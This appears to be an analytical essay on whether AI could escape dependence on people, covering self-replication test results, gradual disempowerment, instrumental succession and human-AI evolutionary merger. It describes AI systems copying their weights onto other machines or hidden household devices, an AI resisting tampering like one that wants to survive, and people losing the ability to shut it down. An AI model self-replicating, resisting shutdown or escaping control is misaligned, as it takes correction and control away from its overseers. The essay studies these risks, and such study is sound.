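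Several developments could make AI less dependent on people. Robots that could repair data centres and power stations would remove the most urgent need for people, and robots that could mine raw materials and build and run chip factories would remove the rest. More efficient models would do more with existing chips. AI that copies itself onto household devices could rely on people maintaining those devices for their own use. AI systems might also pay or persuade people to do the physical work. They would still depend on people, but people could find it much harder to use that dependence as leverage.

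The best objection to Bodmer's word "completely" is Hintze's point that no organism builds itself from nothing. Humans can't make some of the amino acids they need and have to get them by eating other organisms. Viruses use their hosts' cells for almost everything, yet they evolve very well. If self-replication meant copying yourself without any outside help, no living thing would qualify, so it would be unreasonable to require that of AI.

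This answers Bodmer on evolution but not on control. People can choose not to make chips, but a cell can't choose whether to host a virus, and wheat can't choose whether to be eaten. An AI system that needs people therefore differs from a virus that needs a host, at least while people know they are supporting the system and can agree to stop. A replicator hidden in television boxes would be more like a virus, because people wouldn't know they were supporting it.

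Bodmer is probably right that AI couldn't outlast humanity without full replication. But his claim that it couldn't be an existential threat is too strong, because killing or ruling people doesn't require the ability to replace them. He calls autonomous drones dangerous and worries about engineered viruses, and an AI system could help someone make such a virus without copying itself.

### The state of the evidence

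The evidence that AI can copy itself and evolve without people is strongest for copying files, which has succeeded in many tests, and weakest for making chips and power, where there is almost nothing to test.

| Ability | What the evidence shows | What it leaves out | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files and starting the copy | 11 of 32 systems did it when told to (Pan and colleagues) | Closed models, whose weights are out of reach, and any resistance | Strong for downloadable models under test conditions |
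| Keeping copies running on computers obtained without help | Up to 33% success for a model copying itself, and up to 81% for one installing another model (Air and colleagues) | Real defences, the search for targets and long-term survival | Moderate in easy tests, with no confirmed case outside them |
| Passing on useful changes | Tiny models inherited errors and improved under selection (Hintze), and notes raised success from 45% to 84% in five generations (Digital Trends) | Capable models that compete and evolve without people | Strong under human selection, weak without it |
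| Making chips and power | No demonstration. AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair | Robots that could take over mining, manufacturing and repair | No evidence that AI can do this without people |

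## Whether people could lose their position while AI still depends on them

People could lose their position to AI systems that still needed them, without any system escaping first. AI systems can't yet make chips or electricity, so people could stop them by refusing to supply either. But the Victorians Butler wrote about couldn't live without their cattle and sheep, and still ruled the animals. People might gradually lose influence over their own institutions, or they might merge with AI into a single evolving unit and not be the part in charge.

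### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems couldn't run without them. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But an institution that needs people's work also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, however they vote. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they think AI could remove it by replacing people in nearly every role, even if no AI system seeks power.

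In a market economy, companies make what their customers will pay for, and most customers get their money from work. As AI takes over the work, people's spending has less influence on what companies make. Imagine an economy that produces 100 units of goods a year, of which households buy 80. AI then raises production to 1,000 units, but nearly all the added output is chips, power and services that AI-run companies buy from one another, and households still buy 80. Nobody is poorer, but households' share of spending has fallen from 80% to 8%, and most companies no longer have a reason to find out what households want. People would also become poorer if those companies bid up the price of land and electricity.

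Culture has depended on people even more directly, because an idea could survive only in human minds. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, could grow only by attracting converts and taking in children, and have shrunk from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful. Printing, radio and television carried ideas much further, but Kulveit and colleagues, like Harari, point out that people still had to create the ideas and pass them on. AI systems can write texts, choose which ones to show, read them and write replies, so an idea could spread widely without passing through a human mind. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts this point. Culture has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to if AI made their work obsolete.

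But that constraint was always loose. The *Malleus Maleficarum* spread through human readers and probably helped get many people killed. A text that only machines read does no harm until it affects a decision, so this part of the argument matters most where AI systems already make decisions.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and people have won rights by threatening to withhold their money or obedience. In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building in Moscow. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and kept order with machines would have much less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

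*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to an oil state, which gets most of its income from oil instead of its citizens' work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies while giving citizens little say in government. These two countries show that people can keep a decent income and still lack influence.

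The paper argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after workers. Norway's history offers some support for acting early, since the country was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example can't show what would happen in a country that didn't.

### How losses in one area spread

People could tolerate losing influence in one area if they could regain it through another. For example, voters could support taxes on AI companies to replace lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes harder because the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules. People who are used to asking AI for advice and company may more readily accept it in courts and ministries. A government that restrains AI may fall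 behind rivals that don't.

Some remedies also just move the problem. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people who once had thousands of possible employers depend on one source of money, so their ability to control their government matters far more than before.

### Owners, voters and the law

Many retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions without doing paid work, and shareholders can profit from companies whose business they barely understand. Critics of the argument infer from these examples that people could own an AI economy without working in it.

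Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replies in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that the landed aristocracy owned much of the capital and controlled the political system at the start of the industrial revolution, yet failed to keep its relative power, partly because the form of capital changed. His example is good evidence that ownership doesn't preserve power, but it is also evidence that ownership can keep people comfortable, since many aristocrats stayed rich for generations. The people who took over from the aristocrats also had human needs.

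Other critics point to people's political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, called an A-corp, and considers the objection that such companies would speed up the loss of human influence. It answers that governments can tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI."

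A formal power can fall out of use, though. The British monarch can still refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. But English kings lost power partly by force, not just because others had become better at governing. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against one king and beheaded him, and their successors drove out another. People would probably resist losing control of their governments too, so the process might be less gradual and less peaceful than its name implies.

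*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the matter as bargaining. When two parties gain by working together, each can expect what it would get alone plus a share of the gain. Suppose people could produce 20 units alone and 120 together with AI, and the two split the gain equally.

| AI could produce alone | Gain from working together | People get |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
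| 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

People's share falls as AI depends on them less, even though total output is the same in every row. In the last row they still get the 20 units they could produce on their own, which suggests that an AI with no need for people might leave them alone. The paper objects that people need land, food and energy. An AI that could outbid them for these would reduce the 20 units as well.

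Law can keep the weaker side above that level by penalizing the stronger side for breaking an agreement. But according to the paper, the penalty has to stay large relative to what the AI can produce. A $10 million annual fine will restrain a company that earns $11 million a year but hardly affect one that earns $10 billion. The threat of cutting off chips or power is more durable, because a larger AI economy would lose more from it. The paper notes that control over computing preserves people's leverage.

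Only people who can cut off the supply have this leverage. If 8 million people were enough to run the world's chip factories, data centres and power stations, AI would depend completely on people but not need 99.9% of them. Those 8 million could demand good terms for themselves. Everyone else would have to hope that these workers were generous, and that employers or governments couldn't replace the ones who refused to work. This is the most likely way for most people to lose their position while AI still depends on humanity.

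The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the whole argument. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and notes that an individual is already powerless if society unites against him. Societies rarely do this, so most people are safe, and he sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to unite against people either.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, since nobody has ever directly steered humanity. It says that people can lose this capacity through many small, often sensible delegations. This wouldn't require a conspiracy, just as American farmers replaced horses by buying tractors one after another, without coordinating.

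The mechanisms are plausible, but people have seen little evidence of them so far. The job data show at most that some young workers have been displaced from particular occupations, and households still do most of the buying.

### Instrumental succession

Many arguments about AI takeover rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, objects that today's language models have no fixed goal of their own and take on whatever goals their users bring.

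Estep then points out that AI companies already do these things on their models' behalf. A company guards its model against theft and tampering, tries to stop rivals from copying its abilities, buys chips and power for it, and trains a better version. It does this to make money, so the model needs no desire to survive. But the company can also delegate this work to AI, and Estep expects that doing so will gradually transfer agency, meaning the power to decide and act, from people to AI:

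1. People make the important decisions, and the AI learns from what they do.
2. The AI does most of the work, and people direct and review it.
3. People stop reviewing individual pieces of work and only supervise the system as a whole.
4. The work becomes too difficult for people to judge, and their approval no longer gives them control.

He compares this to a car whose autonomous system learns from a human driver and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. His main evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the company's code. This fits the second step but doesn't show that the later ones will follow, since programmers still tell Claude what to write.

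Estep also claims that AI systems will inherit the dispositions their controllers act on. This is less convincing, since a vault doesn't come to value its own safety because a bank hires guards for it. However, an AI system whose job was to stop anyone from tampering with it would behave much like one that wanted to survive. It would need instructions that specify very clearly whose attempts to change it or switch it off were legitimate.

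People might also become unwilling to use an off switch that still worked. If an AI system ran a country's hospitals and electricity, shutting it down could do more harm than whatever had gone wrong. A city depends on lorries in the same way, but the people who run them can change the routes while the lorries keep running. People at the fourth step wouldn't understand their AI system well enough to correct it, so they could only keep it or give it up.

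Estep wants companies to keep people involved while AI improves itself, and wants governments to regulate what the companies do as well as how the AI behaves. He also proposes that people continue merging with AI, as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. Finally, he suggests that AI systems should eventually merge into one coordinated global system, which would end the competition between them. This last suggestion is risky. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience to its many parts, which fail in different ways, and a single system would give up that diversity. If it went wrong, people would have no independent system to check it against or turn to instead.

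### How two microbes became one cell

Merger has a precedent in biology. Cells with nuclei, which make up animals, plants and fungi, arose perhaps two billion years ago from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a simple cell that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the bacterium's became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Rainey (2023) considers this beyond dispute because the genes of each part still resemble those of its living relatives.

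The partnership probably began loosely, with each microbe making use of the other. Dependence alone would not have turned them into one organism. Butler's red clover and bumblebees also need each other, but they reproduce separately, so either could later find another partner.

Inheritance made the difference, because once the bacterium lived inside the archaeon, the host passed some of the bacteria to the new cells whenever it divided. The two partners now reproduced together, so natural selection could act on the pair. A bacterium that harmed its host by multiplying was likely to die with it, while pairs that worked well together left more descendants. Over time the bacteria lost nearly all their genes, many of which moved to the nucleus. Human mitochondria, which descend from these bacteria, have only 37 genes, and neither partner can now live alone.

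In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that outside rules can supply this shared inheritance when the partners cannot reproduce together. Rainey describes an experiment with 60 mixtures of red and green bacteria, which were identical except for their colour and the fact that the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose at random which mixtures to keep, green bacteria had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to half red and half green, which look yellow, both kinds survived.

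The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate, so the rule for reproducing whole mixtures was enough to preserve the partnership. Models suggest that the partners would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance without the rule, but this experiment didn't show them doing so.

### People and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey thinks a law could do the same for people and AI. It might require every person to carry an AI device, and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and an AI that had learned from their parents' lives. If some combinations of person and AI left more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination. Rainey expects people and AI to become more dependent on each other until the law was no longer necessary.

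One could say the same of hammers, which parents can also leave to their children. Rainey replies that a hammer can't learn from its owner or respond to what the owner does, so it can't adapt to a family as AI might.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, develop the idea for AI that is part of society's infrastructure. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In the possible future Rainey and Hochberg describe, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.

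| Step | In the origin of cells with nuclei | Between people and AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Neither partner could live alone | Partial evidence. AI can't do without people, and people rely on AI for some tasks but could live without it |
| Shared inheritance | New cells received both partners | Very weak evidence. Some children get a parent's phone, apps or subscriptions, but no rule makes families pass on an AI |
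| Selection on the pair | Pairs that worked better left more descendants | No evidence that combinations of people and AI reproduce and compete as units |

The second step faces two practical obstacles. First, selection needs differences between families, but families don't differ much in the AI they have because most people who use AI assistants use models from a few large companies. Second, companies replace these models often. A company that did so twice a year would replace its model about 50 times in one human generation. A child could still inherit the AI's memories of the family, but the model using them would come from the company, not the parents.

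In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that current AI doesn't take the last two steps. He classes today's language models as persistent infrastructure, which may change how people evolve but doesn't reproduce together with them. He considers two ways AI could go further: AI systems with their own lines of descent could become partners of people, or AI could pass from parents to children. The first requires self-replicating AI, which nobody has yet found outside a test. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, adds that it is unclear how people and replicating AI could enter such a transition.

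Businesses might reach this point sooner, because they needn't wait for children to grow up. Companies already vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that closely resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this by storing a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a form that people can copy. For example, a warehouse business might use AI to schedule the work, train new staff and decide whom to keep. Its owners could copy the AI to a new warehouse in another town and hire local workers, and the new warehouse would run much like the first. If the market rewarded the warehouses that copied themselves best, the businesses would evolve, and workers would keep their jobs insofar as they followed the AI's routines.

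Franchises already copy their manuals and training from town to town, and this would do the same thing faster and more exactly. Unlike mitochondria, the people in such a business would be replaceable and would have children outside it. This is still the most plausible of Rainey's examples, because companies would have a reason to try it and it would need no new law about families.

He calls these transitions "autogenic" because one partner comes from within the other's lineage, as AI comes from people. A partner with this origin can still harm the lineage it came from. For example, a tumour that spreads between dogs when they mate descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago, and it has evolved as a parasite ever since.

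*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contained Rainey's 2023 paper, treats scenarios of this kind as more speculative than the issue's other lines of research. That seems right. The theory is useful mainly as a reason to look for AI that passes from one generation of people or businesses to the next and affects how many successors they leave.

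### Whether merger would be augmentation or displacement

A merged human–AI unit needn't have a single mind, even if it evolves as one individual. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else such a unit would need to become a cognitive individual. A beehive reproduces as a unit but doesn't think as one, and Otto and his notebook may form one mind even though they don't reproduce together. So the reassuring claim about Otto, that there was nobody else to take over, doesn't automatically apply to a merged unit. The person and the AI in it could disagree, and one of them would have to give way.

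Merging with AI augments a person as long as that person decides what the AI is for and can change it or put it aside. The same AI displaces the person if an employer or a law requires it and it makes decisions that the person used to make. A warehouse worker who must follow an AI's instructions to keep her job has lost a say in her own work, even if the AI makes her more productive.

The human groups that controlled the AI half would probably benefit most. Rainey worries that states, or political and religious groups, could alter what parents' devices passed on to children and so bias the children's behaviour towards those groups' aims. Everyone in such a society might be more capable than before, but most people would still have lost their say in how to live and what to teach their children.

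For the species, whether merging with AI would be augmentation or displacement depends on which partner controls the whole. If people set the goals and AI carried them out, the merger would be the largest augmentation in history. Rainey warns that people could instead end up like mitochondria. But if an archaeon engulfed the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, as many biologists think, then the host became the nucleus and the newcomer became subordinate. People are the hosts of AI, so by that analogy they would stay in charge. A single case can't settle which outcome is more likely, because it can't show whether control usually goes to the host or to the partner that handles the information.

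Hochberg tells the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because past transitions in which the parts lost their autonomy produced more complex and stable organization. But a more stable whole doesn't necessarily benefit its parts. If humanity were in the position of mitochondria, it would have lost its dominant position without losing a war or any of its members, even though AI still depended on it for everything.
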